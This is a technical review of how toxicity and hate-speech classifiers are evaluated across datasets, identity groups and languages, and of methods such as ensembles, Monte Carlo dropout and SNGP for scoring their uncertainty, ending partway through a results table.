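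Classifiers must be compared using the same rule for choosing thresholds. *LLM knowledge for improved Out-of-Distribution Tabular Prediction* (2026) describes how using different rules can create a false improvement. A new method appeared to beat the baseline by 0.089 in F1 at a threshold of 0.5 on diabetes data where the new population had a higher base rate. The advantage disappeared once the baseline's threshold was also tuned on the source data. The paper recommends tuning every method's threshold, including the baselines', on source data only. Tuning on labels from the new data would make the results too optimistic, because a site normally lacks those labels when it starts using a classifier.

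### Errors by identity group

An average over all comments can hide serious errors that affect a small group. Suppose a test set of 10,000 comments includes 300 harmless ones that mention gay people, and the classifier flags 120 of them as toxic. The false positive rate for those 300 comments is 40%, but the errors lower overall accuracy by only 1.2 percentage points.

Worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy in any group of comments, makes such errors visible. The version of Civil Comments that treats demographic groups as separate domains splits the comments mentioning each of eight identities into toxic and non-toxic, which gives 16 overlapping groups. Accuracy is recall in a toxic group and 1 minus the false positive rate in a non-toxic one, so a change in the base rate alone doesn't affect it. Without the split by label, a classifier could miss most of the toxic comments that mention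 an identity and still have high accuracy for that identity, because most of the comments are non-toxic.

On this dataset, a classifier trained in the usual way had an average accuracy of 92.2% and a worst-group accuracy of 56.0%. Giving toxic comments more weight in training raised worst-group accuracy to 69.2% but lowered the average to 89.8%, so a team that compared only the averages would have chosen the first classifier.

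Worst-group accuracy counts a missed toxic comment and a wrongful flag as equally bad, though the people running a site may consider one worse. Its groups also depend on which identities a comment mentions, so it doesn't measure whether the classifier is unfair to comments written by members of a group. Low accuracy on a group may partly reflect disagreement between raters about comments that mention that identity.

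AUROC computed separately for each group can miss a classifier's bias against that group. If the word "gay" raises the score of every comment that contains it by a similar amount, the order of those comments stays the same, and so does the group's AUROC. But the site uses one threshold for all comments, so it will hide more harmless comments that contain the word. To detect this, a tester can compute AUROC on the group's harmless comments together with toxic comments that don't mention the group.

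### Reporting a comparison

If 2.5% of comments are toxic, a random test set of 1,000 contains only about 25 toxic comments. If the classifier flags 20 of those 25, its measured recall is 0.80, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.61 to 0.91. With 10,000 comments, 250 of them toxic, the interval at the same recall is 0.75 to 0.84. Precision takes less labeling to estimate, because people only need to label flagged comments. Estimating recall also requires finding the toxic comments that the classifier missed, which are only one in every 186 unflagged comments in this example.

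The Kenyan sample in *HateDay* is an extreme case, with 31 hateful tweets out of 20,000. Perspective's average precision on it was 9.1%, with a 95% interval of plus or minus 6.1 points. The U.S. figure was 12.3%, plus or minus 3.4, so the data don't show that Perspective works better on American tweets than on Kenyan ones. India's figure, 42.9% plus or minus 5.8, is clearly higher than both.

Tonneau and colleagues calculated these intervals with the bootstrap. The tester draws comments at random from the test set, allowing repeats, until the new sample is as large as the original, then computes the measure on it. The tester does this at least a thousand times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval. Treating comments under the same article as independent can make the interval too narrow, so Yue and Vance resample whole articles.

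Testers should score every method on the same comments, since a different split can change the score by more than the difference between two methods. They can then use the bootstrap to get an interval for that difference by scoring both methods on each resample and subtracting one score from the other. This is usually more precise than checking whether two separate intervals overlap, because an unusually hard sample tends to lower both scores and so affects their difference less.

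The bootstrap does not measure how much results vary between training runs. Networks start from random weights and process the training data in random order, so two runs on the same data produce different classifiers. A fair comparison requires training each method with several random seeds and reporting the mean and spread of the results. The spread can be much larger for accuracy on small groups than for average accuracy. In the Civil Comments test above, the standard deviation over five seeds was 0.1 percentage points for average accuracy and 3.6 for worst-group accuracy, so a gain of two or three points in worst-group accuracy from a single run could easily be due to chance.

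The results table should include the scores of a classifier with no skill, computed separately for each test set. These are 0.5 for AUROC, the base rate for AUPRC, and the accuracy and macro F1 of calling everything non-toxic. An AUPRC of 0.30 would be about twelve times the no-skill value on comments with a base rate of 2.5%, but slightly below it on a hate-speech dataset in which 31% of the texts are hateful.

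## How far accuracy falls on other data, and why

Toxicity classifiers usually do worse on data from a new source, but in English-language studies the drop ranges from almost nothing to more than 30 points of macro F1. Its size depends on which datasets the researchers pair, what they compare the new score with, and which metric they report.

### What to compare the new score with

Most studies train a classifier on one dataset and compare its score on held-out items from that dataset with its score on another dataset. Koh and colleagues point out that the new dataset may be harder for any classifier, so this comparison mixes the effect of the shift with a difference in difficulty. They recommend using the same test set to compare the original classifier with one trained on the new source or on a mixture of both. Few studies do this because it takes a lot of labeled data from the new source.

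Yin and Zubiaga (2022) published enough results in *Hidden behind the obvious* for both comparisons. They fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language model, by continuing its training on three sets of labeled tweets. Each classifier sorted tweets into abuse, offensive language and normal speech. The table gives macro F1.

| Training data (size of whole dataset) | Tested on AbuseEval | Tested on Davidson | Tested on Founta |
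|---|---|---|---|
| AbuseEval (14,100 tweets) | 0.634 | 0.466 | 0.582 |
| Davidson (24,783 tweets) | 0.477 | 0.752 | 0.633 |
| Founta (99,996 tweets) | 0.544 | 0.582 | 0.738 |

The Davidson classifier scores 27.5 points lower on AbuseEval than on its own test data. Of those points, 11.8 reflect a harder test, since even a classifier trained on AbuseEval reaches only 0.634 there. The Davidson classifier scores 15.7 points below that. The usual comparison, between a classifier's scores on its own data and on new data, can also understate how poorly it does on the new data. The AbuseEval classifier loses only 5.2 points on Founta, but it scores 15.6 points below a classifier trained on Founta. Some of that gap may come from the amount of training data, since Founta is seven times as large as AbuseEval.

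### Studies from 2018 to 2021

Researchers began to test hate-speech classifiers across datasets in about 2018, and Yin and Zubiaga reviewed the early results in 2021. In one of the studies they describe, Gröndahl and colleagues (2018) found that two types of neural network lost more than 30 points of macro F1 when trained on one Twitter dataset and tested on another. Arango, Pérez and Poblete (2020) found losses of about 30 points when they applied two leading classifiers to the HatEval dataset. They also found mistakes in the original evaluations that had inflated the starting scores. The developers of one classifier had used the test data when extracting features, and those of the other had duplicated posts before splitting the data. Part of the fall was therefore due to these mistakes rather than to the change of dataset.

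Swamy, Jamatia and Gambäck (2019) fine-tuned BERT on four Twitter datasets and, according to the review, found drops of 2 to 30 points. Two of the datasets transferred well to each other, probably because their creators had searched Twitter for similar terms. Testing on a different dataset therefore does not always involve a large shift in the data.

Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko trained BERT on the Wikipedia toxicity labels and tested it on tweets from two other collections. The classifier flagged 94% of the tweets labeled abusive and 62% of those labeled hateful, but only 35% of the racist tweets and 26% of the sexist ones. It correctly classified 96% of the normal tweets as non-toxic.

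Macro F1 does not reveal these failures. It was about 0.89 on both the held-out Wikipedia comments and the tweets. Abusive tweets made up 72% of the toxic tweets in the test, so they largely determined the score. The classifier caught about 80% of the toxic tweets overall, but it would have caught only 54% if the four toxic classes had been equally large.

### BOSS, a benchmark of hard cases

In *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023) built BOSS, a set of tests of how models handle unfamiliar data in five language tasks. For toxicity, the training data are 60,000 comments from Civil Comments, half of them toxic. The tests use 97,320 other Civil Comments and three unfamiliar datasets: Implicit Hate, a 940-statement test set from ToxiGen, and AdvCivil. Yuan and colleagues made AdvCivil by adding typos and distracting sentences to Civil Comments,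 as a user might do to evade a classifier. Three people then removed texts that no longer made sense or fitted their labels, which left 823.

The table gives accuracy in percent. Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned T5, a pretrained language model, on the training comments. They only prompted the other models, describing the task in words and in some cases including a few labeled Civil Comments as examples.

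| Model | Civil Comments | AdvCivil | Implicit Hate | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5, fine-tuned | 87.2 | 57.5 | 63.8 | 68.8 |
| T5 with 3 billion parameters, fine-tuned | 86.3 | 60.8 | 63.1 | 70.6 |
| LLaMA-7B, with examples | 89.7 | 20.2 | 63.6 | 59.7 |
| text-davinci-003, no examples | 74.2 | 69.1 | 60.6 | 69.0 |
| text-davinci-003, with examples | 78.2 | 66.0 | 62.0 | 77.0 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo, no examples | 76.1 | 80.6 | 52.7 | 72.8 |
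| gpt-3.5-turbo, with examples | 60.2 | 80.6 | 54.7 | 76.1 |
| Calling everything non-toxic (estimate) | 89 | 19 | 62 | 56 |

The accuracy of the fine-tuned T5 model in the first row falls by 30 points on AdvCivil, 23 on Implicit Hate and 18 on ToxiGen. Yuan and colleagues chose these datasets partly for their difficulty, so the falls are larger than typical. They tested the model on seven unfamiliar datasets and excluded four. They excluded one, from a white supremacist forum, because accuracy on it was still 80.4%, two because their texts were too similar to Civil Comments, and the fourth because it came from Twitter, like Implicit Hate, and was less challenging. Accuracy fell by an average of 24 points on the three datasets they kept and 8 points on the four they excluded.

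The accuracies are also hard to compare across datasets because the share of toxic texts differs so much. A small prompted model, T0-3B, scored 10.6%, 80.9%, 38.5% and 44.2% on the four tests. It probably labeled nearly every text toxic, so its scores should be close to the share of toxic texts in each dataset. Its score on Implicit Hate fits this explanation, since 39.6% of that dataset is hateful. The last row of the table uses these scores as estimates of the toxic shares.

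LLaMA-7B has the highest accuracy on Civil Comments, but on both Civil Comments and AdvCivil it scores within about a point of what it would get by calling everything non-toxic, so it probably detected very few toxic comments. gpt-3.5-turbo scores about 81% on AdvCivil, which is about what it would get by calling everything toxic. Without examples, it was wrong on 23.9% of Civil Comments. Only about 10% of the comments in that dataset are toxic, so at least 13% of all the comments must have been harmless ones that it flagged.

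Yuan and colleagues conclude that fine-tuned models do better on familiar data and prompted large models do better on unfamiliar data. For toxicity, the strongest support is the ToxiGen result. The classes there are nearly balanced, and text-davinci-003 prompted with examples beats the fine-tuned T5 by 8 points. On Implicit Hate, no model in the table beats the no-skill estimate by more than about two points. Yuan and colleagues also warn that the large models may have seen some of the test texts during their original training.

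Yuan and colleagues also varied the size of the model and the amount of training. Versions that were more accurate on Civil Comments tended to be less accurate on AdvCivil. Yuan and colleagues suggest that these versions relied more on superficial cues, which the typos and added sentences destroy. The different proportions of toxic text could explain the pattern more simply. About 90% of Civil Comments are non-toxic and about 81% of AdvCivil texts are toxic, so a model that becomes more reluctant to flag comments gains accuracy on Civil Comments and loses it on AdvCivil. Comparing AUROC would help to separate the two explanations.

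They also tested five training methods meant to make models more robust. None improved accuracy on Implicit Hate or ToxiGen. The best result was on AdvCivil, where a method that slightly perturbs the model's inputs during training raised accuracy from 57.5% to 63.6%. However, another table in the paper lists the ordinary fine-tuned model's accuracy on AdvCivil as 50.7% instead of 57.5%, so a six-point gain may not mean much.

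### Identity groups within one corpus

Performance can also fall within a single corpus when the mix of comments changes. CivilComments-WILDS, described in the previous section, tests this by reporting accuracy for 16 groups of comments, one for each pairing of eight identities with a toxic or non-toxic label. Koh and colleagues used 269,038 comments for training, 45,180 for choosing settings and 133,782 for testing, and kept all comments on the same article in one of these three sets.

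Giving toxic comments more weight had raised worst-group accuracy from 56.0% to 69.2%, and more elaborate methods brought little or no further improvement. Group DRO, which concentrates training on whichever class currently has the larger error, reached 69.1%. Four methods that also took account of whether a comment mentions Black people scored between 65.6% and 70.0%. They slightly improved accuracy on comments that mention Black people but lowered it for some other groups, such as harmless comments that mention LGBTQ people.

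The next table gives error rates for the group DRO classifier, with toxic shares calculated from the group sizes.

| Identity mentioned | Toxic share of test comments | Harmless comments flagged | Toxic comments missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christian | 9.4% | 7.4% | 30.8% |
| Female | 13.8% | 10.0% | 26.3% |
| Other religions | 14.9% | 12.6% | 28.0% |
| Male | 15.4% | 11.6% | 24.9% |
| Muslim | 23.3% | 19.3% | 27.9% |
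| LGBTQ | 27.5% | 24.0% | 26.3% |
| White | 28.2% | 26.6% | 21.2% |
| Black | 31.5% | 27.8% | 20.4% |

The classifier wrongly flags harmless comments about Black people nearly four times as often as harmless comments about Christians. The false positive rate rises almost in step with the share of comments about a group that are toxic. This suggests that the classifier treats the identity itself as evidence of toxicity, but it doesn't prove that the classifier relies too heavily on identity terms. Even a classifier with accurate probabilities would tend to give higher scores to comments about a group with a larger toxic share, and so would flag more of the harmless ones.

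The gap between average and worst-group accuracy doesn't isolate the effect of shift either, because all the groups appear in the training data and some may be harder to classify. Koh and colleagues could not check this by training a classifier on each group separately, because some groups were too small. For example, fewer than 4% of the training comments mention Black people.

### Results from 2026

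Language models can now write abuse in large quantities. In *PersonaHate* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, scored higher on machine-written texts than on three sets of posts by people, although detectors trained on people's posts might be expected to do worse on machine-written abuse. Its F1 was 85.5% on HateBenchSet, a benchmark of 7,838 machine-written texts about 34 identity groups, compared with 79.7% on HateXplain, 76.0% on Davidson and 56.2% on Measuring Hate Speech, a collection from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit.

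Machine-written text was therefore not the hardest test for Llama Guard 3, and 11 of the 15 existing systems in the comparison had their highest F1 on HateBenchSet. Its hate speech came from fixed prompt templates, which may have made it more uniform than what people write. The 29-point difference for Llama Guard 3 is not an estimate of the effect of shift, because F1 depends on the share of hateful text and the benchmarks define hate differently. Zhang and colleagues also removed merely offensive posts from Davidson and HateXplain, which took out many borderline cases.

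Edman, Dementieva and Fraser (2026), in *From Specialization to Generalization*, come closer to isolating the shift because they keep each test set fixed. They combined 36 English datasets, with about 650,000 training examples, and rewrote the labels as answers to written instructions. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters, on the full collection. For each of nine test datasets, they also trained a version without that dataset's training examples. Across 17 tasks, the average score was 70.3 with the dataset's own examples and 56.4 without them. Without any fine-tuning, the model scored 50.4.

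Most of this 14-point difference comes from tasks with unusual labels. Five of the tasks only require the model to decide whether a text is hateful, offensive or sexist. Leaving out the dataset's own training examples lowered macro F1 on these tasks by 2.6 to 7.7 points, or 5.0 on average. The drop was 27.8 points when the model had to name the type of sexism, and 50.7 points on a HatEval task that involves deciding, among other things, whether a tweet targets an individual. It was 10.6 points on the Wikipedia toxicity labels, which cover six kinds of toxicity.

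The small falls on yes-or-no tasks are encouraging, but the test data probably differed less from the training data than in the early studies. The 35 datasets left for training include many collections of tweets, so a held-out Twitter dataset was still fairly familiar. Edman and colleagues also didn't train an older type of classifier on the same 35 datasets, so we can't tell from their results whether the improvement comes from the newer model or the broader training data.

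Training on a dataset does not always improve a model's score on that dataset's test set. On HatEval's yes-or-no task, Qwen3-4B scored 58.1 before any fine-tuning and 56.8 after training that included HatEval. This fits the evidence that annotators labeled some hashtags and terms differently in HatEval's official training and test sets.

Changing the language can cause much larger falls. Bokaei, Magdy and Webber (2026), in *When Does Hate Transfer?*, fine-tuned a separate copy of LLaMA-3-8B on hate speech in each of 14 languages and tested every copy on all 14. Macro F1 was between 75 and 96 when the training and test languages matched. The English-trained model scored 78 on French, 74 on Spanish and 69 on German, compared with 94, 90 and 90 for models trained on those languages. The Chinese-trained model scored only 38 on Arabic, where labelling every post harmless would score 33 because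 about half of the test posts are hateful.

Linguistic similarity predicted these results better than the other factors that Bokaei and colleagues measured, such as dataset size and whether the posts came from the same years. They hypothesize that shared culture may explain some of the rest. The English, French, German and Spanish posts all come from one 2024 publication and cover 2016 to 2023, so similar collection methods may also have helped transfer between those languages.

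Adding data from other languages did not always help. A model trained on all 14 languages together scored 16 points lower on both Persian and Malay than models trained on each language alone. Training on groups of languages that had transferred well to each other raised scores by 0 to 6 points.

### Keywords and veiled abuse

Swearwords and slurs clearly influence classifiers. Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko found one topic in the Wikipedia comments that consisted almost entirely of profanity. Their classifier caught 99% to 100% of the hateful, sexist and racist tweets that matched this topic, although it missed most sexist and racist tweets overall. It also flagged 74% of the normal tweets that matched, but matching tweets were only 0.1% of the normal class, so these mistakes hardly affected its overall false positive rate.

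How much a classifier relies on keywords depends on its training data. Yin and Zubiaga searched their three Twitter datasets for 1,532 slurs and 298 swearwords. In Founta, 87% of offensive tweets contain at least one of these words, but only 8% of normal tweets do, so a classifier can learn to treat the words as proof that a tweet is offensive. In Davidson, 96% of normal tweets contain one of these words, because the researchers found the tweets by searching for such words. Classifiers trained and tested on Davidson wrongly flagged harmless uses of keywords much less often than those trained and tested on Founta. This comparison can't isolate the effect of keywords, because the two datasets also differ in size, class shares and annotation instructions.

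In all three datasets, classifiers tended to treat veiled abuse, meaning abuse without keywords, as harmless even when the training and test data came from the same source. Performance therefore falls when a new dataset contains more veiled abuse. Only 22 of Davidson's 1,430 abusive tweets (1.5%) lack a keyword, compared with 74% of those in AbuseEval, so Davidson provides almost no training examples of the most common form of abuse in AbuseEval. This probably helps explain why a classifier trained on Davidson scores low on AbuseEval, though AbuseEval also uses a broader definition of abuse.

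AdvCivil comes closest to changing only the wording, because its texts start as Civil Comments and keep their original labels. But its share of toxic comments is about eight times as high as in Civil Comments, so the drop in accuracy doesn't measure the effect of wording alone. A better test would score each comment before and after the rewording and count how often the classifier's decision changes.

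### Topics

Topic is the explanation with the best experimental evidence, because Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko controlled for other differences. They first checked whether the size of the training set or the proportion of each class in it could explain the results. Increasing a balanced training set from 10,000 to 30,000 comments made no difference to average accuracy. Adding more non-toxic comments made the classifier better on normal tweets but worse on every toxic class, so changing the proportions only traded one kind of error for the other.

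They then removed the non-toxic comments about Wikipedia itself from the training set. Accuracy improved on all five classes of tweets, so the change in class shares cannot be the only cause. Recall rose from 62% to 67% for hateful tweets, from 35% to 40% for racist ones and from 26% to 30% for sexist ones. Macro F1 on Wikipedia stayed at 0.89, even though the training set had lost 58% of its non-toxic comments. Topic therefore affects accuracy, but removing these comments solved only a small part of the problem, since the classifier still missed 70% of the sexist tweets.

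Zhang and colleagues also found that broader coverage helps when the amount of training data stays the same. They trained classifiers on different sets of 10,000 machine-written texts and averaged each classifier's F1 over the four benchmarks. The average was 72.4% with texts from one language model about five identity groups. Covering 34 groups raised it to 74.7%. Keeping the original five groups but varying the writing by using eight language models raised it to 76.4%.

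### Label definitions and overlapping authors

Different definitions probably explain much of the gap between 94% recall on abusive tweets and 26% on sexist tweets. The abusive class covers strongly rude or hurtful language in general, much like Wikipedia's definition of toxicity. The sexist and racist classes also include tweets that defend sexism or xenophobia, even in mild wording. A classifier that labels such a tweet non-toxic may be correct under Wikipedia's definition.

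Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko can't tell how much of the difference comes from definitions, because the classes also differ in topic and in how openly they express abuse. Edman and colleagues found a similar pattern, with small losses on familiar yes-or-no questions and large losses on new sets of labels. But naming the type of sexism is also harder than detecting sexism, so those losses don't measure the effect of definitions alone. None of these studies had people relabel the test texts using the training set's question.

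None of them varies how many authors appear in both the training and test data either, so they can't show how much this overlap inflates the in-domain score. CivilComments-WILDS keeps all the comments on an article in the same set, but this doesn't remove the overlap, because the same person can comment on several articles. A researcher could measure the effect on Wikipedia comments without new labels by running the in-domain test twice, once with a random split and once with all of each author's comments in either the training set or the test set.

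## Ways to compute an uncertainty score

Testing a classifier on a new source measures how many comments it gets wrong, but moderators also need to know which ones. An uncertainty score is a number for each comment that should be higher when the classifier is more likely to be wrong. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) separates the method that produces a set of predictions, such as running several networks, from the measure that summarizes them, such as their variance. Most methods work with several measures, so a comparison of scores should name both the method and the measure.

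### Scores from a single model

The simplest uncertainty score uses only the toxicity score p:

u = p(1 − p)

This is the variance of a label that equals 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. It has a maximum of 0.25 at p = 0.5, and falls to 0.16 at 0.80 and to 0.03 at either 0.03 or 0.97. Two other common measures are entropy and one minus the larger of the two class probabilities. If d is the distance between p and 0.5, the three measures are:

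p(1 − p) = 0.25 − d²

1 − max(p, 1 − p) = 0.5 − d

entropy = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

Entropy also falls steadily as d grows, so all three measures put comments in the same order. With three or more classes, the orders can differ. In *To Predict or Not to Predict*, Khallaf and Sharoff (2026) compared uncertainty scores on a two-class task in five languages. Entropy and maximum probability separated errors from correct predictions equally well in every language. Their calibration errors differed, at 0.24 and 0.15 for English, because the two measures use different scales.

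All three measures suit a threshold of 0.5. Suppose a site hides every comment that scores above 0.2. If the scores are accurate, a hidden comment with a score of 0.25 has a 75% chance of being harmless, and one with a score of 0.5 has a 50% chance. But p(1 − p) ranks the comment at 0.5 as more uncertain. Such a site can instead rank comments by the chance that its decision is wrong, which is 1 − p for hidden comments and p for the rest.

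None of the three measures corrects a confident score on an unfamiliar comment. If the "lampfish" comment scores 0.03, p(1 − p) ranks it among the most certain decisions. Temperature scaling divides every f(x) by the same constant, so it would not change that ranking.

### The average of several models and the spread between them

Many different sets of weights fit the same training data about equally well. They tend to give similar scores to comments like those in the training data, but they may give different scores to unfamiliar ones. Bayesian methods describe these possibilities with a probability distribution p(W) over the weights W, and average the score over it:

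p(y=1|x) = ∫ p(y=1|x, W) p(W) dW

Nobody can compute this integral exactly for a large network. In practice, researchers draw M sets of weights, compute a score p_m with each, and take the average, p̄. Kivlichan and colleagues use p̄(1 − p̄) as the overall uncertainty score. It is exactly the sum of two parts:

p̄(1 − p̄) = average of p_m(1 − p_m) + variance of p_m

The average of p_m(1 − p_m) is the uncertainty that remains within each model, and it estimates data uncertainty. The variance of p_m is the disagreement between models, and it estimates model uncertainty. For example, suppose four models score two comments:

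| | Scores from the four models | Average | p̄(1 − p̄) | Data part | Model part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comment A | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Comment B | 0.1, 0.1, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.16 |

Comment A could be a sarcastic remark that divides raters, and comment B could contain a word the models never saw in training. If the averages are accurate, each comment has a 50% chance of being toxic, so a moderator has equal reason to check both. The difference matters more to a team choosing comments to label for further training, because labeling comments like B would probably bring the models into agreement, while labeling comments like A would mostly confirm that people disagree.

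Another measure of the disagreement is the entropy of the average score minus the average entropy of the individual scores. It is 0 for comment A and 0.53 bits for comment B. Researchers call it BALD (Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement) because they first used it to choose examples for labeling.

Averaging the models' scores is useful even if nobody looks at the spread. Any one of the four models alone would have given comment B a score of 0.1 or 0.9, and therefore an uncertainty of only 0.09.

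Gillis and Trappenberg warn that the split between data and model uncertainty is a modeling convention and can change with the inputs. For example, if the models were given the whole thread, they might all score comment A near 0.

### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout is a training technique that sets a random fraction of a network's hidden units to zero at each step, so that the network doesn't rely too heavily on any of them. Developers normally switch it off after training. Gal and Ghahramani (2015) showed in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* that leaving it on approximates Bayesian averaging. The site runs each comment through the network several times, zeroing a different random set of units each time, and computes the average and variance of the scores.

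Monte Carlo dropout requires no extra training if the network already uses dropout, but each comment needs several passes through the network. Kivlichan and colleagues used 10 passes. Khallaf and Sharoff used 20, which took 21.1 seconds for each part of their test data, compared with 1.6 seconds for a single pass.

The thinned networks share one set of trained weights, so they tend to make the same mistakes. Gillis and Trappenberg report that dropout therefore tends to underestimate model uncertainty, particularly far from the training data. The spread of the networks' predictions also depends on the dropout rate, which controls how strongly dropout constrains the network in training. The rate that gives the best accuracy may not give a sensible spread.

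### Deep ensembles

*Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016) proposes training several networks separately, each from different random weights, and averaging their probabilities. According to Gillis and Trappenberg, the networks reach distinct solutions that fit the training data well, while dropout explores only the neighborhood of one solution. They call ensembles the standard by which researchers judge other methods, because several independent comparisons found ensembles more accurate, better calibrated and better at detecting unfamiliar inputs.

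An ensemble of five networks needs five times the training, storage and computation of one network. Five is a common size because each additional network brings a smaller improvement, though Kivlichan and colleagues used ten copies of BERT. Some of the ensemble's apparent advantage over a single network may come from better calibration, since Gillis and Trappenberg cite research in which the advantage narrowed once the individual networks were calibrated.

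Ensembles can also fail on unfamiliar comments. Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* that if every member gives confident predictions far from the training data, their average will be confident there too. Ten networks trained on the same Wikipedia comments could all give the lampfish comment a score near 0.03, so the variance would be close to zero. Ensembles of toxicity classifiers may be especially prone to this because their members usually start from the same pretrained language model and so share most of their starting weights.

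Some ensembles save computing resources by sharing weights among their members, but sharing reduces the disagreement that makes an ensemble useful. BatchEnsemble, for example, gives each member only a small adjustment to a common set of weights. Gillis and Trappenberg cite a 2026 finding that BatchEnsemble's members compute nearly identical functions and are poor at detecting unfamiliar inputs.

### SNGP, a network that measures distance from its training data

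The spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP) is a single network whose output is less certain the further a comment is from the training data. Liu and colleagues call this property *distance awareness*.

The output layer of an ordinary network can make it confident about comments unlike anything in its training data. The earlier layers turn a comment into a list of numbers, the hidden features h(x), and the output layer computes f(x) as a weighted sum of them. The result depends on how far the features lie from the boundary between toxic and non-toxic comments. Such a comment can lie far from that boundary, and its score will then be close to 0 or 1.

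Liu and colleagues derive what a classifier should do instead if it has to guard against the worst case. Outside the training domain, any label is possible, so the safest prediction for two classes is 0.5. The best overall score is a weighted average:

score = P(familiar) × score from training + P(unfamiliar) × 0.5

If the lampfish comment has a 20% chance of belonging to the training domain, its score rises from 0.03 to 0.41, and p(1 − p) rises from 0.03 to 0.24. The comment would then be near the front of a queue sorted by uncertainty. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this rule is conservative. Most unfamiliar comments on a news site are harmless, so a score of 0.41 would usually overestimate toxicity, even though it flags the right comments.

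SNGP approximates this behavior with two changes to the network. One replaces the output layer with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts from similarity to the training examples. The similarity between two comments with hidden features h and h′ is:

k(h, h′) = exp(−‖h − h′‖² / 2)

The similarity between two comments is 1 if their features are identical, 0.61 if the features are a distance of 1 apart, and 0.01 at a distance of 3. If a new comment is far from every training comment, its similarities to them are all close to zero, and the variance of its f(x) rises toward a maximum.

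An exact Gaussian process needs a table of similarities between all pairs of training comments, which would have 10 billion entries for 100,000 comments. SNGP avoids this by passing h(x) through a fixed set of random cosine functions, which produce a new list of features Φ(x) that approximately preserves the similarities. Training then only has to learn a list of output weights β, with f(x) = Φ(x)ᵀβ. In the last round of training, the program also computes how uncertain those weights are:

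Σ = [I + Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) ΦᵢΦᵢᵀ]⁻¹

v(x) = Φ(x)ᵀ Σ Φ(x)

The sum runs over the training comments, Σ on the left is the covariance of the weights, I is the identity matrix, and v(x) is the variance of f(x). Each training comment reduces the variance for comments with similar features, so v(x) stays high where there were few training comments. SNGP then uses the variance to shrink f(x) toward zero. A standard formula for this is:

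score = sigmoid(f(x) / √(1 + πv(x)/8))

For the lampfish comment, f(x) is −3.48. The score is 0.03 with no variance and 0.24 with a variance of 20. The divisor differs from comment to comment, so SNGP can change the order of comments, which temperature scaling cannot do.

The other change, spectral normalization, limits the size of the weights in the earlier layers. Without it, those layers can give very different comments almost the same hidden features, so the new output layer would treat an unfamiliar comment as familiar. In networks like BERT, each layer adds an adjustment to its input. If each adjustment can change the distance between two inputs by at most a fraction α, the distance after L layers is between (1 − α)ᴸ and (1 + α)ᴸ times the original. For 12 layers, that is between 0.28 and 3.1 times if α = 0.1, but between 0.0002 and 130 times if α = 0.5, which guarantees very little.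 A strict limit restricts what the network can learn, so Liu and colleagues recommend a looser one and accept that distances are only roughly preserved.

Both changes were needed in a test on an artificial dataset of two crescent-shaped groups of points. With only one of the changes, the network remained highly confident in some areas far from the points, but with both, its confidence dropped in areas away from them.

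SNGP needs only one pass per comment. *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020) tested a BERT version that sorted requests to a conversational assistant and had to detect those outside the listed categories. Its uncertainty scores were competitive with those of a deep ensemble, and it ran as fast as a single ordinary network. But a new insult may not differ in meaning from the training data the way a request on a new subject does. The hidden features of "Only a lampfish would write this" could be close to those of a harmless sentence about a goldfish, and SNGP would then also treat the comment as familiar.

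### Distance and density scores

A team can also measure distance without changing the network. For the Mahalanobis distance, it runs the training comments through the finished classifier and saves their hidden features. It then computes the mean features μ of each class and a covariance matrix Σ that describes how the features vary within the classes. The uncertainty of a new comment is its distance from the nearer class mean:

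u(x) = min over classes c of (h(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μ_c)

The covariance matrix gives more weight to differences in features that normally vary little. For example, if the features are uncorrelated, a difference of 2 adds 1 to the score when the feature's variance is 4, but 16 when the variance is 0.25.

Density scores fit a probability distribution to the saved features and treat a comment in a sparse region as uncertain. Deep Deterministic Uncertainty (DDU) fits a separate bell-shaped distribution for each class. Robust Density Estimation (RDE) first reduces the number of features and limits the influence of outliers.

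These scores add little computing time, but they require access to the hidden features and the training data. Sites that use an outside scoring service usually don't have that access. The scores can also miss ambiguous comments. If the training data contains many sarcastic comments about other people's edits, "Brilliant edit, genius" is close to those examples and gets a low uncertainty score, even though raters disagree about it.

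### The hybrid method

Vazhentsev, Kuzmin and colleagues (2023), in *Hybrid Uncertainty Quantification for Selective Text Classification in Ambiguous Tasks*, combine distance from the training data with closeness to 0.5. The two scores have different scales, so the method replaces each with its rank among the comments, from least to most uncertain. It then treats comments in one of three ways:

- If a comment is close to the training data and its score is not especially close to 0.5, the method ranks it by closeness to 0.5 among the familiar comments only.
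- If it is close to the training data and its score is very close to 0.5, the method uses its rank for closeness to 0.5 among all comments.
- If it is further from the training data, the method uses (1 − α) × distance rank + α × rank for closeness to 0.5.

The team chooses the cutoffs and the weight α, which is between 0 and 1, on labeled data set aside from training. Suppose the lampfish comment has a rank of 950 out of 1,000 for distance but 150 for closeness to 0.5, where a higher number means more uncertainty. With α = 0.5, its combined rank is 550. That is much higher than 150, but a moderator who can check only the top 10% of comments still wouldn't see it.

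Vazhentsev and colleagues tested the method on five toxicity datasets with two pretrained language models, BERT and ELECTRA. They sorted the test predictions from most to least certain and added up the errors at each cutoff. A lower total is better, but totals depend on the dataset's size and difficulty, so they are comparable only within a row. "Jigsaw" is a public release of the Wikipedia toxicity data, and ParaDetox is a collection of toxic sentences with polite rewrites.

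| Dataset | BERT: closeness to 0.5 | BERT: Mahalanobis | BERT: hybrid | ELECTRA: closeness to 0.5 | ELECTRA: Mahalanobis | ELECTRA: hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaDetox | 21.8 | 10.4 | 9.7 | 27.2 | 11.8 | 11.3 |
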